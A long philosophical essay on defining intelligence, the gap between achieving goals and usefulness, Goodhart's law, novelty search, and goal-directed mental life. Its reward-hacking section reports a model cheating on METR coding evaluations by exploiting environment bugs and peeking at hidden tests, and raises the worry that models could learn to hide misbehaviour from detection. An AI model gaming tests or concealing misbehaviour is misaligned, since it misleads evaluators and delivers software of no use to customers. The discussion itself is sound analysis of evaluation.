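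A wider test would catch her, but a good score on a fixed list of questions can still mislead. In the month after ChatGPT's release, when it ran on a model called GPT-3.5, people claimed it had scored as high as 147 on a verbal IQ test. Guan asked it whether "unreal", "street", "grasp", "unwind" and "wrong" were all opposites of words beginning with R. Whether it agreed depended on small changes in the wording. This is evidence about one early model, not later ones, but it illustrates the problem. Guan compares it to overfitting in statistics, where a formula with a single adjustable number can pass as close as we like to every point on a graph and still miss new points from the same source.

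Guan designed another case, meant to hold however much the test is widened. Chris eats some strange-looking mushrooms and vomits. He does this again and again until the association is strong enough to put him off. Betty vomits once, works out that the mushrooms were the probable cause, and never eats them again. Guan thinks that only Betty acts intelligently, because only she has learned what causes what. We can imagine a "super-animal" that does as well as an ordinary person in a broad range of environments but learns only by association.

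The mushroom example does not support this conclusion very well. Chris poisoned himself many more times than Betty, so a measure of success over the whole period already ranks her higher. Association also fails when a correlation is not causal. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, and an agent that knew only this might try to prevent the storm by holding the needle up. If the super-animal never made such mistakes in any environment, it would be hard to say what it had failed to learn. Guan supports the possibility with a list of things AI could do in 2023, such as recognising images and winning strategy games, but success at many separate tasks does not show that one agent could do everything by association.

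### Instinct and natural selection

Guan's third mushroom hunter, Adam, finds the mushrooms disgusting and walks away. He never gets sick, so he does better than Betty, but he hasn't worked anything out, because his disgust comes from natural selection. In a forest where the disgusting mushrooms are the edible ones, Adam will go hungry, while Betty can learn to eat them.

Some creatures are much more robust than Adam. Chen mentions tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing and extreme pressure, and viruses that infect several species. Chen objects that defining intelligence as successful adaptation would make them intelligent. But surviving in many environments is only one kind of success, and a tardigrade would fail at almost every other task in Υ.

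Natural selection is harder to exclude. It has produced working eyes, wings and immune systems in nearly every environment on earth without understanding any of them. Guan quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who contrasts the millions of years eagles and snakes took to evolve superb vision with the thousand or so people took to build eyeglasses and telescopes. Selection cannot predict that a variant will fail, and removes it only after organisms born with it leave fewer offspring. Guan adds that genes stay nearly fixed during an organism's life and do not directly generate its actions, so they can't adjust when an action turns out unexpectedly.

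Whether this is a counterexample depends on what we mean by a goal. If having a goal requires representing a future outcome, selection has no goals, and the argument's second premise does not apply to it. Someone who counts any accumulation of reward as achieving a goal can't give that answer so easily, because we could describe reproduction as the reward.

### A machine that looks up its replies

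In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that the demand for flexibility does not seem to rule out. He was arguing against the idea, based on Alan Turing's 1950 test, that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a sensible typed conversation. Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. Programmers write out and store every sensible conversation possible in that time. When the questioner types her first remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When she responds, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

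The machine would tell jokes, admit mistakes and use the questioner's name if she had given it. Block concluded that it was about as intelligent as a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. Within the hour, the machine is flexible, because it has a suitable reply to anything she types, but it is inefficient. Someone who can add uses one method for millions of sums, while the machine needs a separate entry for each. It also has no replies for a conversation that runs past the hour.

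Nobody could build Block's machine. If the questioner makes 30 remarks and has 1,000 sensible choices each time, there are 1,000<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>90</sup>, possible conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block accepted that the machine might be physically impossible but denied that this mattered. If intelligence is just the ability to converse sensibly, anything with that ability is intelligent, including machines that could exist only under different laws of nature.

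I think Block is right about the definition, but the table's size matters in practice. Any real system that converses well for an hour must produce many of its replies from something much smaller than the table. So success across a wide range is good evidence of intelligence, even if it isn't what intelligence is.

Defenders can also keep the definition and let the ordinary meaning of the word change. Chen borrows a standard for this from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific definition may depart from everyday usage if it still fits most cases and helps people state more general laws. "Fish" once covered whales and seals, and zoologists narrowed it because the narrower group was more useful to them. By this standard, our reluctance to call a table intelligent is not enough to reject the definition. But the change must bring some benefit, and calling the table intelligent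 would make the word less useful. When we learn that a person is intelligent, we expect her to cope with questions nobody prepared her for, and the table's perfect hour gives us no reason to expect that of it.

In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that facts alone can't decide such disputes. They call intelligence a "thick" concept because it both describes and evaluates behaviour. They treat the choice between defining intelligence by outcomes and by inner processes as partly a choice of values. Some researchers prefer outcomes because they are easier to measure, which is a good reason to use them in a benchmark but a weaker reason to base a theory of intelligence on them.

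Luck, blind procedures and instinct therefore fail as counterexamples when the range of environments is wide. Block's table is still a counterexample to the definition, but it does not undermine the use of success as evidence of intelligence. Natural selection is a counterexample only if we grant that it has goals. Block's table uses an enormous number of stored answers to achieve its results, and natural selection uses an enormous number of lives. An alternative definition of intelligence centres on this use of resources.

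### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed this definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. He argued that skill at a task tells us little about intelligence, because designers can buy as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

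efficiency = (skill reached × novelty of the task) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs both reach a skill of 100 at a card game that is equally new to them, so novelty is 1 for both. The first starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge and needs 40 units of practice, so its efficiency is 100 ÷ 50 = 2. The second starts with 900 units and needs 100 of practice, so its efficiency is 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1. Block's table scores zero because it already contains every situation it can handle, so none of them is new to it. Υ penalises slow learners, since they lose reward while they learn, but it does not penalise an agent for what it knows before the first round.

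Chen objects that children learn better than adults in many studies, so on this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. That is awkward, although adults may still learn more efficiently across a broad enough range of tasks. The definition also needs a rule for ranking learners whose learning curves cross, such as a student who learns quickly and then slows down at 90 per cent, and another who starts slowly and overtakes her there. Chen also says that AI systems would count as far more intelligent than people because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points quickly. This is less convincing, because Chollet divides by the amount of experience, and hundreds of thousands of data points is a lot of experience.

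### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

Chollet released a set of puzzles with his definition, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since developed harder versions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, a set of simple video games on a grid of coloured squares. The games assume only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and other agents, and avoid words and cultural symbols. The player has a few buttons and no instructions, and must find out how the game works and what counts as winning.

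The designers took precautions against several kinds of unintelligent success. A program that presses buttons at random for a million steps must not beat any level after the easy first one. Most of the games are private, so nobody can prepare a list of moves for them. Players also lose points for trying everything. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and an AI system takes 20, it scores (10/20)<sup>2</sup>, or 25 per cent, and if it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a system that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent.

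When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September, reports two scores for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

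The lower score is the right one for comparing models, since every model gets the same minimal interface. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8 per cent by that measure, according to the technology news site TNW in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The higher score shows what Astra can do with the memory features that OpenAI built for it. Those features raise the score greatly. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness, well above its best score in the first. In July, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that retaining reasoning and compressing conversations also greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

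Remembering earlier reasoning doesn't give a model the rules of an unfamiliar game, although TNW's headline credits the harness with the result. Hand-built harnesses can come closer to supplying the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one of them raised an Anthropic model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. Astra's memory features, by contrast, helped across almost the whole test set. Human players also remember their recent thinking, so in this respect the harness with those features is closer to the conditions under which people played.

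Astra also learned efficiently. In the second harness, at maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient. By this measure Astra passes the test that Chollet's definition suggests, but the measure covers only part of the definition. It counts actions in the game and leaves out computation and what the model learned in training. Training helps less in novel games, but it still helps. The foundation suspects that models had absorbed earlier ARC puzzles in training, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code without being told it.

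The foundation says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. It points out that the games are predictable and have fixed, closed-ended goals. Astra had to discover what counted as winning, but the designers had already decided it, and the instructions told it to win.

### Goals of one's own

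The neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee would for this reason deny that such a system is truly intelligent. In his book *Birth of Intelligence*, which TNW's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021) reviews, he defines intelligence as the ability of life to solve complex problems in a variety of environments for the sake of its own replication. Bacteria and trees therefore have some intelligence. AI systems are only "surrogates of human intelligence", because people choose the problems they solve. In Lee's view, a machine could be intelligent, whatever it was made of, if it had its own goals and looked for solutions for its own sake.

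Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, reach a related view by criticising Legg and Hutter's definition. They argue that giving an agent a goal means giving it a problem that someone has already defined, whereas general intelligence begins earlier, when problems take shape. They add that a universal goal that included all the others would not avoid this, because whatever the agent did to achieve some of them would work against the rest. They propose to study how an agent, its surroundings and its goals become distinct, as happens gradually when a baby develops. They call this process open-ended intelligence and present it as a complement to the usual concept. It is difficult to test, because a test would need a fixed agent and goal, and open-ended intelligence assumes neither.

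Chen's own definition lies between these views and the usual one. It combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions. Prediction alone would not be enough, because two people may both foresee rain while only one takes an umbrella. If it were enough, a weather-forecasting system would count as intelligent. Chen also observes that people choose what to predict, whereas someone else chooses for current AI agents. This brings the definition closer to Lee's, but an agent can benefit from a prediction without having chosen the goal it serves.

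The main objection to Lee is that he confuses intelligence with autonomy. Autonomy concerns who sets an agent's goals, while intelligence concerns how well the agent can work out how to achieve them. An engineer who leaves her firm to pursue her own projects gains autonomy, but she doesn't become more intelligent. Lee's definition also ties intelligence to replication, so how well she designs bridges would be irrelevant to her intelligence unless the bridges helped her to have descendants.

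Weinbaum and Veitas have a better case, because finding a good problem takes ability. A doctor whose employer tells her to stop a cholera outbreak may be the first to ask which pump the patients drank from. It took intelligence for her to form the goal of finding that pump, although her employer chose the final goal of stopping the outbreak.

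## Success without usefulness

Suppose the doctor finds the pump her patients drank from, but the outbreak continues because the cholera came from shellfish. She has achieved her goal, and that took intelligence, but her patients are no better off. An achievement is useful to someone if it leaves them better off than they would otherwise have been. That person may be the one who pursued the goal, the one who set it, or somebody else. If the doctor's employer pays her for finding the pump, her success is useful only to her.

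People who say that success isn't the same as usefulness could mean three things. They could mean that achieving a goal doesn't guarantee a useful result. They could mean that it isn't even evidence of one, so learning that someone succeeded shouldn't make us more confident that their success did any good. Or they could mean that success isn't necessary for a useful result, because useful things also happen when nobody achieves a goal.

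Success can be good evidence of usefulness without guaranteeing it or being necessary for it. Imagine 200 investigations like the doctor's. In 100 of them the investigator finds what she was looking for, and 60 of these help to end an outbreak. The other 100 fail, but 10 of them help anyway, perhaps because the questions remind people to boil their water. Knowing that an investigation succeeded therefore raises the chance that it helped from 35 per cent to 60 per cent.

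### Worthless goals and uncounted costs

Some goals aren't worth achieving. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man who is good at difficult mathematics but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls accepted that counting grass is good for this man, given what he is like. Others think that some pursuits are worthless even for people who enjoy them. Either way, the count is useless to everyone else. Achieving a goal can also harm other people, as when a burglar gains what the owner of a safe loses.

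Pursuing a worthwhile goal can also do too much harm. Guan first treats the usefulness of AI as good performance for our ends, but later borrows a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which the two differ. A client who shares King Midas's love of gold asks a machine to exchange everything he touches for an equal mass of gold. The machine does so, even with his dinner, and he starves. He did want gold, but he also wanted to eat and didn't say so.

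Russell's solution is to build machines that learn what people prefer and act on it. Guan doubts that this will be easy, because preferences depend on reasons. Suppose a woman asks a machine for coffee and there is none nearby. If she is thirsty, a glass of water will do. If she is tired and has an important meeting in half an hour, she needs another drink that will keep her awake. The right substitute depends on why she wanted coffee, so the machine has to learn her reason as well.

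### Goodhart's law

People often can't measure what they want, so they aim at a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. This is now called Goodhart's law and is usually stated more generally, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

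Suppose a university wants students who understand mathematics, and admits applicants by their exam marks. Five of its 100 applicants have memorised leaked answers.

| Applicants | Number | Exam mark | Understanding (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised the answers | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Strong | 15 | 90 | 90 |
| Average | 80 | 50 | 50 |

If the university admits everyone, its students' average understanding is 54.5. If it admits the 20 applicants with the highest marks, the average rises to 72.5. If it admits only the top five, it gets the five who memorised the answers, and average understanding falls to 20 even though the average mark is 100.

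Selecting harder on a proxy doesn't always backfire like this. Suppose nobody cheats and marks differ from understanding only through luck. If understanding and luck both follow a bell curve, and luck accounts for half the variation in marks, then applicants who score 20 points above average will typically be 10 points above average in understanding, and those who score 40 points above will typically be 20 points above. The differences in understanding are smaller than the differences in marks, but the university still does best by taking the applicants with the highest marks. Harder selection yields less understanding only if applicants can raise their marks without understanding more, and those who do so are common enough among the top scorers.

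Making a measure a target encourages people to find such ways. Few applicants would memorise leaked answers to an exam that decided nothing. Once the exam decides who gets a place, a high mark is useful to the applicant however she came by it. (Some people also come to want the mark for its own sake.)

The example also shows that the same kind of success can be evidence for or against usefulness. An applicant in the top 20 is probably strong, since 15 of the 20 are, but an applicant with a mark of 100 is certainly not strong.

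### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the reward is often a proxy for what the designer wants. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns reward without doing what the designer wanted, as the simulated runner did by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up.

A system can hack its reward by exploiting a fault in how its success is measured, reaching the right result in a forbidden way, or changing the thing that its designer is measuring. Guan describes recommendation systems whose target is to fit each user's taste. If such a system keeps promoting provocative material and users develop a taste for it, the system fits their tastes better and so meets its target, but the users may have preferred to keep the tastes they had.

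Similar behaviour can spoil tests of a system's abilities. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

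METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In some cases, for example, the model obtained information about the hidden tests that would check its work. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same basic software. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

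| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are meant to take 16 hours or more. Counting cheating as failure may also underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. METR based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on other test results supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not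 change its conclusions.

The highest and lowest estimates are based on different assumptions about the model's goal. The cheating attempts succeeded if the goal was to pass the hidden tests, but failed if it was to write software that works. A program that only finds the tests' expected answers is of no use to a customer who needs the software.

METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect. The model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. The rate of detected misbehaviour is also a proxy for the actual rate, so a developer who trained models to lower it could end up with models that are better at avoiding detection.

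### More code and little more use

A proxy can also exaggerate progress when nobody is cheating. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They asked how much more code people wrote with AI tools, and how much of that increase reached software users.

Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, when developers were less likely to be using AI privately. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, once the initial burst of experimenting had passed. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so developers may have adopted the tools just as they were becoming busier. To check for this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular programming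 tool without AI. Those developers' activity settled about 23 per cent higher, far less than the increase of about 109 per cent for AI agents that work alongside a developer.

The number of commits (saved bundles of changes to code) rose by 180 per cent across all the AI tools, while releases (packaged versions of a program) rose by only 30 per cent. The release figure excludes agents that work unattended, because they cannot publish releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent, which is the fairer comparison.

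Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by bottlenecks. People still have to review code, combine it with other code and decide when to release it. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage delivers *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, their estimates imply that output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × *A*<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25)<sup>−1/3</sup>

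Tools that only complete a programmer's lines raised the amount of code by 228 per cent, so *A* was 3.28. For that value, the formula predicts 55 per cent more files changed at the next stage, and the actual increase was 51 per cent. Demirer and colleagues chose the model's constants to fit these results, so the close match isn't independent support for it. Under the formula, the next stage can't grow by more than about 59 per cent, however large *A* becomes.

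They also examined app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 per cent. The new apps may be worse, or people may have too little time to discover them, and it isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and an app with one user may be very useful to that person.

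These findings support the claim that success doesn't guarantee usefulness, though it may still be evidence of usefulness. Developers who adopted the tools wrote more code and released more software, though not in proportion. The app stores were the only place where more output brought no measurable increase in use.

### Searching without an objective

Something can be useful without being a success, because many useful things, like the cooling effect of the marathon runner's sweat, happen without anyone aiming at them. Alexander Fleming wasn't looking for an antibiotic in 1928 when he noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it.

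Aiming at a result can even make it harder to reach. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To free them, you first have to push them further in, which looks like the wrong direction.

Lehman and Stanley tested this idea with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the exit. Their program scored the robots, copied the networks of the best ones with random changes, and repeated the process. In the ordinary version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, it scored higher the further it finished from where other robots had ended up.

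The novelty score is the average difference between a robot's behaviour and the *k* most similar behaviours seen so far. In the maze, the difference was the squared distance between finishing points. If *k* is 3 and the nearest earlier robots finished 1, 2 and 2 units away, the score is (1 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 3. A robot that reaches a new corridor, 10 units from each of the three nearest earlier robots, scores 100, even if the corridor leads away from the exit.

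The harder of two mazes had dead ends close to the exit, so robots had to move away from the exit before they could reach it. Each method had 40 runs of up to 250,000 robots. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 runs, rewarding closeness to the exit solved it in three, and choosing at random which robots to copy solved it in four. In the easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average, compared with about 56,000 for rewarding closeness.

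Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its best walkers travelled an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for a search that rewarded distance. Robots that fall in new ways score well at first, but once the search has tried the easy ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright to do something new. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims more generally that the more ambitious an objective is, the less helpful it is to reward progress towards it.

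Novelty search has limits. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could score well by wandering into the empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in five runs out of 100, and the ordinary method in two, which is not a significant difference. The result also depends on what counts as new. When the program treated robots as alike if they finished equally far from the exit, even on opposite sides of a wall, it solved the original hard maze in only 11 runs out of 40. Novelty search also doesn't refine a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that it is simply better than pursuing an objective.

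Later researchers have often combined novelty with progress toward a goal. Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment and found that searching for novelty alone solved it fastest, while also rewarding closeness to the exit gave more exact solutions. "Quality diversity" methods look for many different behaviours and keep the best example of each. In 2015, Antoine Cully, Mouret and colleagues used one of these methods to give a six-legged robot a large collection of ways to walk. After they damaged the robot, it could find a way that still worked within its collection in less than two minutes.

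The maze experiment shows that rewarding every apparent step towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it, but not that people do better without goals. The ordinary search failed because it selected for closeness to the exit, which is only a proxy for progress through the maze. A person with a map could keep the exit as her goal and still walk away from it to get around a wall. The researchers also had a goal throughout. They chose to compare finishing points because location matters in a maze, and they checked whether each robot had reached the exit.

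### Well-chosen goals

These failures may only show that people should choose their goals more carefully. Midas could have asked for a fixed amount of gold, and the university could have set a new exam after the leak. On this argument, achieving a well-chosen goal is good evidence that someone has done something useful for herself.

This would be true by definition if a well-chosen goal just meant one that is useful to achieve. To avoid that, we need a way to recognise a well-chosen goal in advance. The person should know why she wants the outcome and roughly what it will take, and it should be hard to appear to succeed without bringing the outcome about. These conditions don't guarantee a benefit. The doctor met them when she looked for the pump, and she was unlucky. But someone who meets them has guarded against the most common ways a success can turn out useless, so her successes should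 help her more often than her failures do.

Success is weaker evidence of usefulness when one person sets a goal and someone else pursues it. If the woman who wants coffee goes to get it herself and finds none, she knows whether water will do. An assistant who knows only her request may bring decaffeinated coffee, which meets the request but won't keep her awake. For people who had no say in the goal, success may be no evidence of usefulness, or even evidence of harm, as it is for the owner of the safe.

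Achieving a goal doesn't guarantee a useful result, and something useful can happen without anyone achieving a goal. But the claim that success isn't evidence of usefulness is false as a general rule. It holds when people try hard to satisfy a proxy that they can meet without delivering what it stands for, and it can hold for people whose interests the goal ignored.

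## Whether all mental life serves goals

The doctor, the programmers and the robots' designers all had goals, whether or not achieving them did any good. But people also daydream in meetings, kick doors in anger and sit watching the sea, and it is less clear what goals they have then. Anyone who believes that all mental life serves goals has to explain these cases.

### Romeo and the iron filings

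The idea that minds exist to pursue ends owes a great deal to William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which compares iron filings with Romeo. If a card covers the poles of a magnet, the filings press against the card forever and never go around it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path to suit it, while the filings have a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing is in the way. James concluded that pursuing future ends and choosing the means to them is the "mark and criterion" of mind.

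Physiologists of James's time applied the same test to frogs. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot. If an experimenter amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Some writers inferred that the spinal cord has a purpose and looks for new means when the old ones fail. James left open whether they were right and cited them only to show which test they relied on.

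James's criterion is weaker than the claim that all mental life serves goals. It is a way to recognise a mind from its actions, and he adopted it only "so far as action enters into it". A pulse is likewise a sign that someone is alive, though there is more to being alive than having a pulse.

Elsewhere James went further and, according to *Introduction to William James*, objected to Herbert Spencer's view that the mind's job is to adjust to its environment. James thought that a mind has interests of its own. He held that attention picks out the sensations that matter to those interests and suppresses the rest, and that concepts divide up experience in ways that help us get what we want. He called consciousness "a fighter for ends", which implies that perception and thought serve goals, as action does.

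About forty years later, William McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, made striving towards a goal a fundamental category of psychology, one that no mechanical explanation could replace. Many of his opponents started with simple reactions and tried to build up to purposes, but McDougall started with the actions we understand best, in which we foresee a result and want it. He called these "the true type of all mental activities" and interpreted more obscure cases in the same way. This method favours his conclusion, because he had picked his starting examples for their clear purposes, whereas a psychologist who started with daydreams might have decided that most mental activity has no goal.

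Another argument that all mental life serves goals comes from biology. Seeing, remembering and feeling all use energy, and natural selection could favour them only if they affected what animals did. An animal with perfect eyesight that never acted on what it saw would have no advantage over a blind one. So seeing, remembering and feeling exist for the sake of action, and action serves goals.

### Active inference

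Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, gives this idea a mathematical form. It assumes that an organism has a model of what causes its sensations and of which sensations to expect. Perception and action then both reduce one quantity, the free energy *F*:

F = D − ln p(o)

- p(o) is the probability that the model gives to what the organism observes. The term −ln p(o) is the "surprise", which is large when the observation was improbable.
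- D measures how far the organism's beliefs about the causes of the observation differ from the beliefs that the model justifies. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise.

Suppose a woman wakes up cold. Her model gives feeling cold a probability of 0.05, so the surprise is 3.00. Given that she is cold, the model gives an 80 per cent probability that the window is open and a 20 per cent probability that the heating has failed. At first she thinks the two explanations equally likely, which makes D 0.22 and free energy 3.22. When she revises her beliefs to 80 and 20 per cent, D falls to zero and free energy to 3.00. Perception cannot reduce it further, but action can. If she shuts the window and feels warm, which her model gives a probability of 0.95, the surprise falls to 0.05.

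In this theory, wanting to be warm is a matter of expecting to be warm. When the woman plans ahead, she chooses the actions that should lead to the lowest free energy later. These include actions that reduce her uncertainty, such as getting up to look at the window. Perception, action and curiosity therefore all serve to reduce free energy.

The theory can show that all mental life serves goals only if it rules something out. Critics pointed out that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise could sit in a dark, silent room. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that creatures like us do not expect to spend our lives in dark rooms, so staying in one would surprise us. That reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on what the creature is assumed to expect. If theorists can choose those expectations to fit whatever a creature does, nothing it does can count against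 the theory. Friston accepts that the basic principle cannot be falsified, and compares it to a principle in physics. Scientists can still test particular models that use it, such as one that predicts when a rat will explore a maze and when it will head for the food.

The theory would also have to show that reducing free energy is a way of pursuing a goal. In 2020 Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg gave an active inference account of the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. If the mathematics fits a governor, it doesn't distinguish things that have minds from things that don't. Physicists can likewise describe light as taking the quickest route between two points, though light has no goal of getting there quickly. The woman does have the goal of being warm, which we knew without the equation, but she doesn't represent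 low free energy as something to bring about.

### Mind-wandering

A student in a lecture starts thinking about lunch, then about the owner of the café, then about the owner's dog. Zachary Irving, in *Mind-wandering is unguided attention* (2016), argues that this is mind-wandering because nothing keeps the student's attention on course. Attention is guided if a person who got distracted would feel pulled back to what she had been attending to. If a cough distracts the student while he is thinking about the dog, he feels no pull to return to that thought. He would feel one if he had been solving a problem or brooding over a failed exam, so Irving doesn't count either as mind-wandering.

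People's minds seem to wander often. Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010), in *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, used an iPhone app to contact 2,250 adults at random moments and ask whether they were thinking about something other than what they were doing. They said yes in 46.9 per cent of the samples, and in at least 30 per cent of those taken during each activity except making love.

Estimates of how often people's minds wander depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *How pervasive is mind wandering, really?* (2018), Seli, Beaty and colleagues randomly assigned 239 students to one of two versions of the question and sent them ten prompts a day for a week. One group answered yes or no, and the other used a five-point scale from complete focus on what they were doing to complete focus on something else.

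| Answers that count as mind-wandering | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| "Yes" to the yes-or-no question | 40% |
| Anything short of complete focus on the activity | 60% |
| Focus on both the activity and something else, or mainly on something else | 37% |
| Mostly or completely focused on something else | 21% |
| Completely focused on something else | 12% |

People who say "yes" therefore often mean that their attention is divided. In a smaller study, *Long-term dynamics of mind wandering*, the 28 participants could also say that they had no task to wander from. About half of their mind-wandering happened when they had no task.

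None of these figures measures how much thinking lacks a goal. *Mind-Wandering*, a philosophical guide to the subject, describes a student who does her calculus homework during a lecture. She isn't thinking about the lecture, but she is pursuing a goal and her mind isn't wandering. Even wandering thoughts may concern something the person wants to achieve.

The psychologist Eric Klinger has studied this possibility for decades. *Dispatching the wandering mind?* explains his theory that committing to a goal creates a "current concern", a readiness to notice anything relevant to that goal. The concern lasts until the person achieves the goal or gives it up. *Goal Commitments and the content of thoughts and dreams* (Klinger, 2013) describes an experiment in which people heard two stories at once, one in each ear. At certain points, the experimenters had altered a few words in one story to relate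 to one of the listener's own goals, and a few words in the other to relate to someone else's. Shortly after each of these passages, the tape stopped and the listeners reported what they were thinking and what they remembered.

In an average session, their thoughts related to 3.73 of the passages about their own goals and 1.95 of the others, and they recalled 2.78 and 1.38 respectively. The difference disappeared when people heard tapes made for someone else, so the altered words weren't simply more interesting. When experimenters played similar word cues to seven sleepers and then woke them, 34 per cent of the cues about the sleepers' own goals turned up in their dreams, compared with 11 per cent of the rest.

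A goal can start to influence mind-wandering within minutes. *Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind* reports an experiment by Ezequiel Morsella and colleagues, who told people they would soon have to answer questions about American states, then gave them a different task. About 70 per cent found their minds wandering to American geography.

These experiments show that goals cause many wandering thoughts, but a goal can cause something that doesn't serve it. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. It occurs to him that he could let go, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the man on purpose. Something similar may be true of the people who thought about American geography. Their goal brought the subject to mind,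 and this may have left some of them better prepared, but they weren't necessarily thinking about it in order to prepare. Irving likewise concludes that mind-wandering has purposeful causes but unfolds without a purpose.

*Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind* raises a difficulty for Irving's account. It describes a woman who is reading a novel when a meal in the story sets her daydreaming about becoming a celebrity chef. She keeps feeling pulled back to the novel but can't resist the fantasy. Her attention is guided by Irving's test, yet her mind is plainly wandering. The paper proposes that a person's mind wanders when she voluntarily lets other things direct her attention. This accounts for people who let their minds wander on purpose, as they say they do in up to 40 per cent of reports in laboratory studies. A passenger who puts down her book and daydreams to pass the time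 has a goal, but she hasn't chosen any of the thoughts that follow as a means to it.

Not all wandering thoughts concern goals. *Why do we think?* (Mildner and Tamir, 2024) cites earlier research in which 47 per cent of thoughts were relevant to a goal.

### Actions that express emotion

Wandering thoughts mostly happen to people without their intending it, but the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse argued in 1991 that some things people do intentionally also serve no purpose. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, discuss her examples, which include jumping for joy, gouging holes in a photograph of someone you hate, covering your face in shame when it is already dark, and rolling in your dead wife's clothes. Hursthouse called such actions arational. The person does them intentionally and would not do them without the emotion behind them, but does not believe they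 are a means to anything.

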